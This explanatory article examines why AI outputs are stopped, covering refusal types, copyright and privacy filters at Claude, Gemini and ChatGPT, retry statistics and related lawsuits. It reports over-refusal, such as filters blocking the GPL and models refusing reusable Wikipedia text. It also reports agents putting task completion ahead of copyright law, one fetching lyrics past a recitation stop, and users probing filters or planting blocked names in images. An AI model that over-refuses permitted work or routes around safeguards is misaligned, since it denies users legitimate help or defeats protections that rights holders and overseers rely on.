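# Why the Reason an AI Output Was Stopped Matters for Agents, Users and Evaluators

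## How an output gets stopped, and four reasons for stopping it

A stop occurs when a system running a large language model withholds, cuts off or declines an output because of its content, rather than because the output finished or ran too long. The model may decline a request in its own words, or a separate program may check the request or the answer and withhold the output. Users encounter stops in a chat window, and developers encounter them through an API, the channel by which one program sends requests to another company's model. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and calling a model repeatedly, encounter them partway through a job. Evaluators count stops to measure how cautious a model is.

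To an agent, a stopped output can look like a step that returned nothing. *Claude Code fails to fetch or create the GPL v3.0 license*, by Hacker News user mccoyb, describes a typical case. The user wanted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add a standard open-source license to a project. The agent tried to download the text from gnu.org and got error 429 (too many requests). It then tried to write the license itself, and the API returned error 400 with the message "Output blocked by content filtering policy". When the user pasted the whole license into the prompt, the agent created the file.

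What the agent should do after the second failure depends on the cause. If the service is overloaded, the agent should wait and try again. If Anthropic objects to the license, the agent should tell the user and stop trying. One commenter under the post guessed that the block was a guardrail against accidentally relicensing a client's code. In *Tell HN*, freedomben got the same message four times with a related license, the AGPLv3, and began to suspect that the block was intentional. But Anthropic writes in its help page, *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?*, that the message generally comes from efforts to keep Claude from reproducing existing material and reflects no judgment about the content. If that is the cause here, the agent should fetch the file with an ordinary download command, so that the text never passes through the model's output. The filter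 protects no one in this case, because the GPL lets anyone copy its text word for word.

### Where a stop arises and what the program sees

Every reply over the web carries an HTTP status code. A 200 means that the server handled the request successfully, codes in the 400s put the fault with the request, and codes in the 500s put it with the server. One might expect stops to arrive as errors. Many do not, as the three types in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* show:

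| Type of refusal | What the calling program receives | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming classifier refusal | A response with the stop reason "refusal" | During streaming, when content violates policies |
| API input and copyright validation | A 400 error | When input fails validation checks |
| Model-generated refusal | Ordinary text | When the model itself refuses |

A model refusal is the hardest of these for software to notice. It has the same form as any other answer, so a program has to read the text to detect that it contains an apology instead of the requested code. Refusals are also the most common kind in research. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. The model wrote a message that did not comply in 77% of cases, while an API error showed that a safety filter had been triggered in only 2%.

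A classifier refusal comes from a separate program that checks requests or outputs. The response has HTTP status 200, which indicates success, and the refusal is recorded in the stop reason, the field for why generation ended (Google and OpenAI call it the "finish reason"). The sample response in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* has an empty list instead of text, zero output tokens, and a field for the policy area, "cyber". Monitoring that tracks only error rates will miss the refusal, and Anthropic lists it as a success in a batch of requests.

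Claude can also return an empty reply when nothing has blocked its output. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, it sometimes returns two or three tokens and no content after receiving a tool's result, because it treats its turn as complete. The stop reason is then "end_turn". Developers can fix the order of the messages or, if that fails, send a new message asking Claude to continue, which would not help after a classifier refusal.

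A 400 error means the API rejected the request outright, but the code alone doesn't show why. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists it for problems with a request's format or content, and also for customers who have reached a spending limit. The license case doesn't fit neatly into Anthropic's table, which puts copyright checks under input validation, because the message mccoyb received was about output.

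Other companies differ in which stops they report as errors. When Microsoft filters a prompt, the caller gets an error, and when it filters the answer, the caller gets a response whose finish reason is "content_filter". Google runs a classifier for suspected child sexual abuse images on requests to Claude models, and Google's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* lists status 200, the HTTP code for success, for requests it blocks, so a developer has to learn each provider's conventions separately.

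### Before, during and after the answer

If the prompt itself is stopped, the model has not written anything yet, so there is no partial output to handle. But most chat services stream text, sending it piece by piece as the model produces it, and a classifier may interrupt after an agent has received half a file. Anthropic tells developers to treat such partial output as incomplete and discard it. Discarding the text does not undo any command the agent has already run from it.

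Claude Code, a widely used agent, already distinguishes between stops, at least by where they come from and how far the answer had got. According to Anthropic's documentation, it re-sends a request once if the output filter stops the response before the model has finished its reasoning or begun any text or tool call. It does not re-send a request if the connection drops after the model has completed a tool call, because the call could then execute twice. It also never re-sends a request that the customer's organization has denied under its policy check, even to another model, because the objection is to the request's content.

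Some checks finish only after the text has been sent. In the asynchronous mode of its filter, Microsoft guarantees a signal within roughly 1,000 characters of the offending passage, so a short answer could appear in full before the flag arrives. Without streaming, the model may write a whole answer that the user never sees. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes filters that clear the content of a blocked response and give the model no feedback. Unless the agent's own program passes the reason on, the model's next step begins with no information about what went wrong.

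### Four reasons

Providers forbid many kinds of output, but four reasons cover most of the cases that matter here. The first difference among them is whom they protect.

- Recitation is output that closely reproduces existing text, usually from the training data. Stopping it protects whoever owns the text, and protects the provider from that owner's claims.
- Privacy leakage is output that exposes personal information, which Microsoft defines as anything that can identify a particular individual. The protected person is usually absent from the conversation.
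- A policy violation is content that the provider's rules forbid whatever the model's abilities, such as hate speech or sexual content. The rules protect the people such content targets and those who would have to read it.
- A capability hazard is help that could add to someone's ability to cause large-scale harm, as in cyberattacks or biological weapons. The protected party is the public.

How much the user's intent or identity matters depends on the reason for stopping the output. Neither makes much difference to whether a recitation filter fires, and Anthropic acknowledges that people trigger it without wanting to copy anything. Intent matters afterwards, because users who keep trying to extract copyrighted text can lose their accounts. When the concern is privacy, identity can reverse the decision, since there is no need to hide a phone number from its owner. Legality is a poor guide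 to these privacy decisions. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, a study that sorts refusals by reason, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) point out that a model may refuse even to search public records if the result could help a stalker.

For many policy violations, whether an output is blocked depends on the developer who built the application. Google lets developers set the threshold for several kinds of harm, and illustrates this with a prompt that asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. Under the strictest setting, the filter blocks the sample response as harassment with a "medium" score, even though Google defines harassment as comments aimed at another individual. The same response would pass under the most lenient blocking threshold. Other limits are fixed for every customer, most notably the one on child sexual abuse material.

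Who is asking matters most for capability hazards, where it is also hardest to tell from the text. Attackers write exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, and defenders write the same programs to test systems. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that security researchers using Claude Code were suddenly blocked from exploit development and vulnerability analysis that they had been able to do days before. One researcher, Tim Becker, tried to resume several sessions and got the same error each time. Anthropic acknowledges that benign security work can trigger its cyber category.

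Whether rewording would fix the problem matters in practice because an agent can reword by itself. Rewording usually fixes recitation, and *SHIELD* (2024), a study of copyright compliance in language models, notes that models often offer a summary in place of the text. The exception is a task that needs the exact words, such as reproducing a license, where a paraphrase can't replace the original. Rewording can't make a home address safe to include, but the model can leave it out and keep the rest of the answer. An insulting passage can often be toned down, unless the insult was the whole request. Working attack code stays dangerous even if its variables are renamed, so a safe answer to that request has to contain less information.

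One remedy for capability hazards is to retry the request on a weaker model, which is called fallback. Anthropic justifies the filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by saying that more capable models need stronger protection against misuse, and it suggests retrying blocked requests on the older Sonnet 4. Fallback works poorly for the other reasons for stopping an output, since a home address, for example, is just as private when a weaker model prints it.

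### When the reasons overlap

Suppose a user asks a model to reproduce in full a commercial manual on breaking into a particular make of router. The answer would be both recitation and a capability hazard. An agent that learns only of the copyright problem will paraphrase the manual, which resolves that problem but leaves the attack instructions intact. A better set of categories would not prevent such overlaps. Von Recum and colleagues developed 16 categories but gave up on making them mutually exclusive, because one can almost always construct a request that falls under several.

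Overlap also complicates counting. The refusal rate is the share of requests that end in a refusal, and a pooled refusal rate counts every stop, whatever the reason. What counts as a refusal depends on the method. *SHIELD* looked for set phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot comply", which finds model refusals but would miss an empty response from a classifier. Li and colleagues left the filter's 2% out of their analysis because it contained no wording to study. A high refusal rate is reassuring on a set of harmful prompts but a fault on a set of harmless ones.

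That fault, stopping a request that the system should have answered, is called over-refusal. A false positive is narrower and occurs when a filter or classifier flags an acceptable request or output by mistake. The two often coincide, as they did with the license. But an overcautious model can over-refuse without any classifier being involved, and when a classifier wrongly flags a request, a fallback model may still answer it.

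### The case for a single category

One good reason to treat every stop alike is that it makes software simpler. A developer who handles each reason separately must write and test a branch for each one, and revise the code whenever a provider changes its list. Anthropic advises developers to centralize their handling on the single stop reason "refusal" and to avoid code that depends on how a particular model behaves. Services that pass requests to many providers have even more reason to simplify. One of them, OpenRouter (2025), announced a standard set of finish reasons so that the same code would work across providers. Its *ChatFinishReasonEnum* has five values, and only one, "content_filter", is for stops related to content. OpenRouter also returns the provider's original reason.

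The quality of the labels also matters, because a program that acts on a wrong reason may do worse than one that acts on none. People disagree about reasons even when they can read the full exchange. When von Recum and colleagues had four annotators label the same 501 refusals, all four chose the same category in 27% of cases. In about 10%, they used four or more different categories between them. The researchers deliberately picked unusual examples, so ordinary traffic should be easier to label. But some of the difficulty came from refusals that gave no clear reason, and those also occur outside unusual samples. In the study by Li and colleagues, 23% of model refusals offered no rationale, though three older models gave such refusals far more often than the rest. Another 70% appealed to ethics, which justifies a refusal but seldom helps a program decide what to do next. Labels from classifiers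 have gaps too. Anthropic leaves the category empty when a refusal matches none of its named areas, and warns that the wording of its explanations may change.

The remaining argument for a uniform message is that it slows down misuse. Someone who wants forbidden help can learn from a precise label which filter they set off, change that part of the request and try again. A uniform message also withholds this information from honest users, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how many users of each kind there are and how much harm a successful attempt could do. Anthropic expects such probing. To disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, it charges for certain refusals that arrive before any output, including biological ones, though it still names the category in those refusals.

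## Copyright stops at Gemini and Claude

Google and Anthropic both stop output that closely reproduces existing text, but they report it differently. Claude returns an error about a "content filtering policy", which some developers mistake for an objection to their request. Gemini returns the finish reason RECITATION, so developers know at once which filter they triggered. They often still can't get their answer, because Google offers no way to switch the filter off and its advice for avoiding it only sometimes works.

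### Gemini's finish reasons

Five of Gemini's finish reasons can mean that a filter stopped the output:

| Finish reason | Why generation stopped | Can the customer configure it? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFETY | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit or dangerous content | Yes, with a threshold for each category |
| RECITATION | Possible reproduction of existing text | No |
| SPII | Sensitive personal information | No |
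| PROHIBITED_CONTENT | Prohibited material, usually child sexual abuse material | No |
| OTHER | Any other reason, such as a language Gemini doesn't support | No |

Google turns the configurable safety filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but a developer who keeps the defaults can still run into RECITATION. Changing the safety settings won't help, because they control a different filter. A reply in the forum thread *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API* says that nothing bypasses the check, but then suggests a higher temperature, different safety settings or another attempt.

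Google's separate list of reasons for rejecting a prompt does not include recitation. A developer can send Gemini an entire lease without having the prompt rejected for recitation, and Gemini stops only when its answer starts to resemble existing text. The model gets no feedback about the stop, so a second attempt starts with the same information as the first unless the developer adds an instruction to avoid the passage.

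The labels are even more specific in the Interactions API, which is now Google's default interface for Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents*. An unsupported language, for example, has its own code. But Google's *API errors* tells developers to "modify your input and retry" for every blocked output, whether the code is for recitation, personal information or prohibited content. That advice is reasonable for recitation, since a different prompt may lead to different wording, but bad for prohibited content, where an agent that followed it would be searching for a version of the request that gets past a filter for child abuse material.

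### What a higher temperature does

Google's *Troubleshooting guide* suggests reducing recitation by making the prompt and its context as unique as possible and using a higher temperature. Both changes make the model less likely to continue a passage it has memorized.

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random using those probabilities. Temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely token. If one token is 49 times as probable as another at a temperature of 1, it is 49 to the power 1/T times as probable at temperature T. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the ratio, to 2,401.

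Temperature has a large effect on whether a model reproduces a long memorized passage. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the memorized next token has a probability of 0.98 at every step, and a single alternative has the other 0.02. The chance of reproducing a 100-token passage is then 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. At a temperature of 0.5, it is about 96%. Real models have many alternatives at each step and can return to a passage after one changed word, so the true effect is smaller but in the same direction. Many developers set a low temperature when extracting data from documents because they want consistent results, but this also makes the model more likely to reproduce memorized text exactly.

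A more distinctive prompt lowers the probability of memorized text. When a user asks for the opening of a standard lease, the memorized wording is the most likely answer, but no memorized text fits a request for a table of which repairs the landlord pays for.

Neither change helps when the task requires the exact words. If a developer transcribing a scanned contract raises the temperature until the filter no longer fires, the transcript gets through only because it contains errors.

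The advice on temperature is also out of date for Google's newer models. Google deprecated temperature and two related settings on July 21, 2026. According to *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model ignores custom values for them, and *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove them. Before that, the *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended leaving the temperature at 1.0, the top of the range given in the troubleshooting guide. An agent that follows the recitation advice on Gemini 3.6 Flash will raise the temperature and effectively resend the same request, with no error to show that the change was ignored.

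### When three attempts are enough

The remaining option is to retry. Suppose the filter stops each attempt with probability 0.3, independently of the others. Three attempts then all fail with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so about 27 of every 1,000 requests would end without an answer, which many applications could tolerate.

The calculation assumes that each attempt fails independently of the others. Suppose instead that 300 of the 1,000 requests involve text that the filter always stops, and the other 700 never trigger it. Then 30% of first attempts still fail, but after three attempts all 300 requests remain unanswered and the program has wasted 600 retries. In an intermediate case, half of the requests fail with probability 0.6 on each attempt and the rest never fail. Again, 30% of first attempts fail, and three attempts leave 108 requests unanswered.

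When the failure probability p varies between requests, the share that fail three times is the average of p³. This is never lower than the cube of the average p, so 2.7% is the lowest failure rate that three identical attempts could produce. Developers can check whether failures are independent by comparing the failure rates of first and second attempts. If they are independent, 30% of second attempts fail too, but if the cause is fixed in the document, nearly all of them do.

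Several developers have reported the second pattern:

- The developer behind *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search* sent the same prompt several times and got a recitation stop each time. The files were the developer's own. The record of one attempt shows 584 tokens spent on the model's reasoning and no answer.
- In *Recitation Error Issue w/ Audio*, a developer had transcribed a large set of public recordings without trouble until one file failed on every retry.
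- A program log from June 2026, in *Gemini 3.5 Flash API returns empty output file for specific stage2_chunk requests*, shows a recitation stop inside a loop of three attempts. The developer reported that certain requests still produced an empty file after the retries. The prompt in the log was 58,851 tokens long, so three attempts would process about 177,000 tokens for nothing.

*Gemini API Empty Response Bug Report* describes a similar problem with 50 scanned German company directories from the 1930s. The same five files produced empty responses every time, even after the developer reduced the number of simultaneous requests and split the files again. The failures are unlikely to be random, because if each file had an independent 10% chance of failing, those five would all fail on a second run only one time in 100,000. No error message gave the cause, so recitation is only one possibility.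 The same files worked in Google's web interface.

These reports show that some stops come from the document, and for these a third attempt is no more likely to work than the second. The reports can't show how common persistent stops are, because people whose second attempt succeeds have little reason to write to a forum. One retry uses few resources, so it is worthwhile. After that, the program should change the task or the method.

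The probability can also change overnight. In *RECITATION just started out the blue* (2024), Martin Phee reported processing 3,000 PDFs one day without a problem, then getting many recitation stops the next day with the same prompt. The PDFs were freely available on the US Food and Drug Administration's website. A retry rule tuned to the first day's failure rate would not have worked on the second.

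### How a matching filter works

One would expect a filter that compares output with stored text to stop output repeatedly for the same document. Google's and Anthropic's help pages don't explain how their filters make the comparison, but *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes one design in detail.

The system starts with a collection of texts that the model should not reproduce and takes every run of 25 consecutive characters from them. It records the runs in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each run, several formulas turn the characters into positions in the row, and the system sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an answer, the system uses the same formulas to look up every run of 25 consecutive characters in it. If any bit for a run is 0, the run is certainly not in the collection, and if all are 1, it almost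 certainly is.

The method then merges overlapping hits into longer quotations. A run of k hits, each starting one character after the last, is a quotation of 25 + k − 1 characters, so 76 hits make a quotation of 100 characters. The method never misses an exact quotation of 25 characters or more. Merging also detects answers assembled from overlapping fragments.

A Bloom filter can report a match by accident, because other runs may have set the same bits, but long series of accidental matches are rare. If one window in 100 produced an accidental match, independently of its neighbors, ten in a row would occur about once in 10²⁰ tries. So when such a filter flags a whole license, the text does match. Stopping it is still a mistake, because the filter doesn't record who is allowed to copy the text.

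OpenAI appears to use something similar. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024), a study of the New York Times lawsuit against the company, tested its filter by asking models to repeat particular texts. Output that exactly matched certain articles came back much more slowly or not at all. From this and other evidence, the researchers inferred that OpenAI combines a Bloom filter with suffix arrays, which are sorted indexes for finding any passage in a large body of text. Not every Times article triggered the filter, but parts of the documentary *Francesco* did, including parts that no Times article had quoted. OpenAI's stored collection therefore seems to include some text from outside the Times but not all of the newspaper's articles.

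This kind of comparison explains why harmless material is so often affected. Open-source licenses are copied word for word so widely that a model has probably memorized them and a collection gathered from the web probably contains them. A filter can't distinguish a novel whose copyright has expired from one published last year unless someone has recorded the dates and removed the older book from the collection.

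Users' own documents match stored text because much of their wording isn't unique. Companies publish their documents, reuse paragraphs and start from templates. When Gemini stopped on Phee's government documents, it cited a patent application as the source. In *Encountering the finishReason*, a team with full rights to its documents found that some of the stops came with a link to a copy on the open web. The stops continued even though the team had stated its rights in the prompt and described the task as optical character recognition, the conversion of scanned pages into text. A statement of rights may influence a model's response, but it doesn't affect a filter that only compares the output with stored text.

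### A legal assistant stopped on its users' documents

In June 2026, Daniel described in *finishReason* how such stops affected his company's legal assistant, which summarizes and analyzes documents that users upload, such as contracts, leases, and police and court reports. Gemini returned RECITATION partway through its answers increasingly often. In one case, the prompt contained 255,707 tokens, most of them from the documents, and the filter stopped the answer after 347 tokens.

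Gemini's response did include a finish reason, along with a message that the content "may contain material that resembles existing copyrighted works". But the answer field was empty and lacked the usual entry identifying the speaker. Daniel's application read Gemini's responses through a software kit from Vercel that checks whether each response has the expected form. The missing entry made the check fail, so the kit reported a validation error instead of a recitation stop, and users saw a generic error message.

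An accurate label is useful only if it reaches the program handling the response. Developers can guard against losing it by reading the finish reason before they check the rest of the response, and by testing their code with both blocked and normal responses.

Daniel also asked whether a high rate of recitation stops could affect the company's account, quotas or rate limits, because he didn't want ordinary legal work to look like abuse. Google's troubleshooting guide doesn't address this. His worry is understandable, because Anthropic reserves the right to suspend people who repeatedly try to extract copyrighted text. If a provider judged customers by their number of stops, automatic retries would make an innocent customer look worse, since one lease that was stopped on every attempt would count three times. It would be fairer to count documents and consider whether the customer had supplied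 the text.

### Claude's misleading message

Claude's users have a different problem, because the error "Output blocked by content filtering policy" sounds like a judgment about offensive or dangerous material and doesn't mention copying, its usual cause. On its help page, Anthropic justifies the restriction on copying by saying that Claude's purpose is to generate new content and ideas.

Chris Drake's *How to turn this off?* (2026) shows that the error's wording can mislead even people whose job is to explain it. Drake was using Claude in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and kept getting the error in several unrelated projects. Cursor's support first attributed it to Claude's content safety filters and suggested switching to another model. Another user defended the block as a safety measure. A better clue was Drake's observation that each time, the agent was trying to write out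 something it would have made more sense to copy, such as the license file Drake attached as an example. A member of Cursor's staff later confirmed that the error came from Anthropic and linked to an explanation.

In the meantime, Drake had planned a workaround that would detect the error and automatically tell the agent to reword its output before trying again. That would be sensible for an ordinary paragraph, but worse than the error for a license, because a reworded license is a different legal document and the project's owner might publish it without noticing. Anthropic's documentation carries a similar risk. For this error, Anthropic advises Claude Code users to rephrase their last message, take a different approach, or go back to a point before the block, but it doesn't mention copying the file.

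Programs also differ in whether they retry. The error record Drake posted from Cursor marks the failure as not retryable, whereas Claude Code sometimes re-sends the request.

Other users have read a political or commercial motive into the error. After four blocked attempts to add the AGPLv3, freedomben imagined Claude one day refusing to work on any code under that license, and planned to start moving to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A Reddit user tested a range of licenses on Claude Sonnet 4.6. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude AI Blocks Copyleft Software Licenses* quotes the user's conclusion that Anthropic may block licenses that prevent commercial use of code. Copyleft licenses require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same terms.

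The results don't fit that theory well. According to gentic.news' *Anthropic Blocks Claude from Outputting GPL, Apache, 7 Other Licenses*, an AI-generated article based on the Reddit post, Claude refused to reproduce eight licenses, including the GPL, the AGPL and Apache 2.0, but reproduced five, including MIT and two versions of BSD. Apache 2.0 is not a copyleft license, and the GPL and AGPL both allow commercial use. Length explains the results better. The longest of the five licenses Claude reproduced has little more than 200 words, while Apache 2.0 has well over 1,000 and the GPL more than 5,000. A restriction on reproducing long texts would produce the same division, whatever the license terms.

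The test was also informal, and the refusal that gentic.news quotes is in Claude's own words, so it came from the model. The API error may not follow the same pattern. Still, even a short message such as "This answer closely matched existing text" would have given all of these users a better starting point.

### What the agent should do instead

The agent in mccoyb's case went wrong before any filter intervened, by giving up on the download after a single 429 error. For such errors, Google recommends retrying after one second, then two, then four, with small random variations so that many programs don't all retry at once. The agent wrote the license from memory instead. Even when no filter intervenes, this is slower than copying the text and less reliable, because a model can change a word in a 5,000-word document without anyone noticing.

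If the task needs the exact text, the agent should copy the file with a tool. It can download the file again after a pause, use another official copy, or look for one on the computer, since many Linux systems come with common licenses installed. It can then confirm that nothing has changed by comparing the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the published one. When no text file exists, as with a scanned page or a recording, a dedicated transcription program is a better choice than repeated requests to a language model.

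If the task doesn't need the exact text, the agent can avoid the stop by writing less of it. A user who wants to know whether a license allows commercial use needs a summary and perhaps the relevant sentence. The legal assistant could ask Gemini to explain each clause in its own words, then use ordinary software to insert the original wording from the uploaded file by page and paragraph number. The user would see the same quotations without Gemini having to generate them.

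Pasting the license into the prompt also worked for mccoyb. Anthropic's filter may make an exception for text the user supplied, though one success is weak evidence. Judging by Daniel's case, Gemini makes no reliable exception.

Copying the GPL is harmless, but an agent that meets a recitation stop while writing out a current song and then downloads the lyrics has bypassed the protection. The agent therefore has to check the rights to a text before copying it, and current agents don't do so dependably. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) introduced Copyright-Bench, a test of whether agents choose copyrighted material in realistic commercial tasks. The agents often put completing the task ahead of the law, and better task performance did not reliably go with better compliance.

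Violations fell sharply in every model family when users told the agents to comply with copyright law. When users told them to disregard legal constraints, open-weight models chose copyrighted material much more often, while proprietary models changed less. People given no instruction about copyright chose protected works about as often as the proprietary models did, but people told to comply did better than any model. A developer who tells an agent to copy files instead of generating them should therefore explicitly tell it to check the license first, and may want a person to approve any copy whose status is unclear.

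### The lawsuits behind the filters

Providers have strong legal reasons to stop too much rather than too little. In October 2023, Universal Music, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic, alleging among other things that Claude reproduced their songs' lyrics. In an agreement the court approved in January 2025, Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails against such output and apply them to new models. If the publishers find the guardrails failing, they can notify Anthropic, which must then investigate. The agreement did not settle whether Anthropic may train on lyrics, and in March 2025 the judge declined to block such training while the case continued.

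OpenAI lost a similar dispute in Germany. GEMA, which manages rights for composers and lyricists, sued over nine German songs, and in November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favor. The court held that the model contained copies of the lyrics, because simple prompts could retrieve them, and that the answers were further copies. It held OpenAI responsible for those answers, rather than the users who typed the prompts.

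These cases make letting a protected lyric through much worse for a provider than blocking a license. The lyric may lead to damages or a complaint that the provider has broken an agreement, while the blocked license loses a developer some time and perhaps makes them change provider. Microsoft, which has its own filter for protected material, has the same incentive to err toward blocking. Neither case requires a provider to block the GPL, though. Exempting a list of texts that anyone may copy would remove many of the false positives without letting any protected lyrics through.

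An output filter also addresses only part of the Munich ruling, because the model still contains the text that the filter hides. The study of the Times lawsuit goes further, calling a content filter "an implicit admission" that the model is generating verbatim output that violates copyright. The license cases suggest that this goes too far, because a filter fires when the output matches something, and with the GPL no violation has occurred at that point. But a company's need for such a filter is reasonable evidence that its models have memorized long texts.

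### What researchers have measured

Researchers have mostly studied whether models reproduce copyrighted text, the error that leads to lawsuits. *Beyond English* (2025) tested seven models on song lyrics in several languages and found that many popular models protect songs better in some languages than in others. Protection also varies with the language of the prompt. All the songs were under copyright, so a model that refused to quote any song, even a public-domain one from 1850, would have earned a perfect score.

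*Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025), which studied models that process images as well as text, has the same limitation and another. It used a language model to decide whether each response was a refusal, and instructed that model to count irrelevant answers as indirect refusals. It treated refusing requests for copyrighted content as correct, so a tested model that misunderstood the question could receive credit for respecting copyright.

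*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) provides direct evidence of over-refusal, although that was not its focus. To track which social topics models would decline to discuss, the researchers asked them to repeat passages from Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT models occasionally refused on grounds of copyright, often citing the length of the text as well. The researchers considered this overly cautious because Wikipedia's license allows people to reuse its articles. They give no separate rate for copyright refusals, so the finding shows that the problem exists but gives little indication of how common it is.

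The study also shows how refusals made for one reason can be counted under another. When a model said a passage was too long, the researchers retried with a shorter version. If the model still cited length, they counted the refusal in their overall rate of flagged content. Some refusals that cited length also cited copyright. A rate meant to measure moderation of social issues can therefore include cases where the model objected only to repeating so much text.

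*CopyShield* (2026), a benchmark for defenses against copying, has the opposite problem. Its designers needed texts they could legally publish with the test, so they trained models to memorize five public-domain novels and treated the novels as copyrighted. The models learned to predict 99.9% of the tokens correctly. The benchmark is a sound way to compare how well defenses suppress memorized text, and its designers acknowledge that the results may not carry over to copyrighted books. But a defense succeeds on it by withholding text that anyone may copy, so the score doesn't show whether the defense would allow public-domain text in practice.

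*CopyShield* examines a related kind of over-refusal, in which a model that refuses to recite a book also stops answering questions about it. One of the defenses trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The training data included 400 pairs that rewarded useful answers to factual questions. The trained models kept their ability to answer such questions, and one of the two model families improved. *CopyShield* predicts that training without those pairs would have suppressed factual answers along with the copied text.

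## Privacy stops, from ChatGPT's blocked names to masked text

A privacy filter can work from a short list of names, whereas a copyright filter needs a large collection of text to compare with a model's output. ChatGPT users discovered such a privacy filter in late November 2024, when the chatbot kept stopping at the name "David Mayer" without giving a reason. Google's Gemini, by contrast, reports when personal data caused a stop. Amazon's filter can remove the personal data and keep the rest of the answer, which is often enough to solve a privacy problem.

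### The names ChatGPT couldn't write

When users asked ChatGPT who David Mayer was, it began to answer, then erased its text and displayed the error "I'm unable to produce a response," according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*, reported that the error ended the chat and users had to open a new one. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* described the same error for the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) added Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza, and attributed the stops to a hard-coded filter on the model's output.

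Hood's case has the clearest history. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had said Hood, an Australian mayor, was among those found guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said he had reported the bribes. Hood threatened to sue, and according to Ars Technica, OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. The name filter may date from then. If so, the remedy went well beyond the complaint, because blocking his name also blocks the true account of him as a whistleblower.

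Complaints don't obviously explain every name on the list. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal involving Turley, but he had not sued, and he said OpenAI never contacted him. Zittrain said he had not asked OpenAI to exclude him. Mark Walters did sue OpenAI for defamation, yet his name caused no error when Ars Technica tested it.

OpenAI told The New York Times for *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) that it did not comment on individual cases, but that ChatGPT might withhold information about people "to protect their privacy". It explained only the block on David Mayer's name, saying, "One of our tools mistakenly flagged this name." OpenAI lifted that block about a week after the first reports, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that other names still triggered the error.

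### What the missing reason cost

Without an explanation, people guessed at the reason. Some suspected that David Mayer de Rothschild, of the banking family, had asked for his name to be removed, which he denied in a statement that ZME Science quoted. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* described two other theories, that the block came from a request under Europe's "right to be forgotten" or that it was connected to a Chechen militant who had used the name as an alias.

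That alias had already caused trouble for a real David Mayer, a theater professor in Manchester who died in 2023. The militant was on a terror watch list, and the professor's family told The New York Times that sharing the name had disrupted his travel and frozen his payments. OpenAI would not say whether his case was connected to the block. The watch list and ChatGPT's filter were both flawed because they matched a name that many people share.

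Asking ChatGPT for the reason didn't help. When a user disguised the name as "d@vid m@yer", ChatGPT replied that the name "closely matches a sensitive or flagged entity", according to NDTV. Since the filter was separate from the model, the model probably had no information about the decision and gave a plausible guess.

The filter could also break ordinary tasks. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student called David Mayer. The error would not show which name was blocked, so the teacher would have to search for it. The teacher could find a single blocked name among 30 students in five steps by repeatedly halving the list, but would first have to suspect that a name caused the error.

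Ars Technica also expected ChatGPT to fail on web pages that contained a blocked name, which would let a site's owner keep ChatGPT out by adding one. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed that an image could also make ChatGPT fail by hiding "David Mayer" in faint text in a picture of a math equation. The names had no effect in OpenAI's API, so agents that other companies had built on it did not have these failures.

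OpenAI may have had a good reason to say little, because telling users that a particular person had requested removal would disclose something about that person. But an error message could mention a privacy filter and the name that triggered it without saying who had asked for the block. The teacher could then have replaced that name with initials.

### One support ticket under two designs

Suppose a buyer writes to an online shop: "My refund went to my old account, 004417728835. Please send it to 009926154072 instead." An AI support agent has to summarize this ticket for a colleague in payments.

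If the agent runs on Gemini, the ticket itself gets through, because Google doesn't list personal data among its reasons for rejecting a prompt. But if the summary repeats the numbers, it could trigger SPII, Gemini's stop for sensitive personal information. Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* doesn't list which kinds of data trigger it. If bank account numbers do, the filter removes the summary and the colleague receives nothing.

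The shop can't turn this filter off, but its program receives a code indicating that personal data caused the stop. The program can then remove the long numbers from the ticket and resend the request. The code doesn't identify which item caused the stop, so if the ticket also contained an address and a passport number, the shop would have to guess.

Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models from several developers, has a configurable filter called Guardrails. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes three settings for each type of personal data. The filter can block the whole text, mask the item with a tag, or only report it. AWS is Amazon's cloud business, and its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) made both blocking and masking available for prompts as well as responses.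 If the shop applies the filter to the response, the outcomes compare as follows:

| Design | What the colleague receives | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, SPII stop | Nothing | Personal data may have been present |
| Bedrock, block | A message the shop wrote in advance | The type of data, the action and the matched text |
| Bedrock, mask | "Refund went to {US_BANK_ACCOUNT_NUMBER}. Buyer wants it sent to {US_BANK_ACCOUNT_NUMBER}." | The type of data, the action and the matched text |

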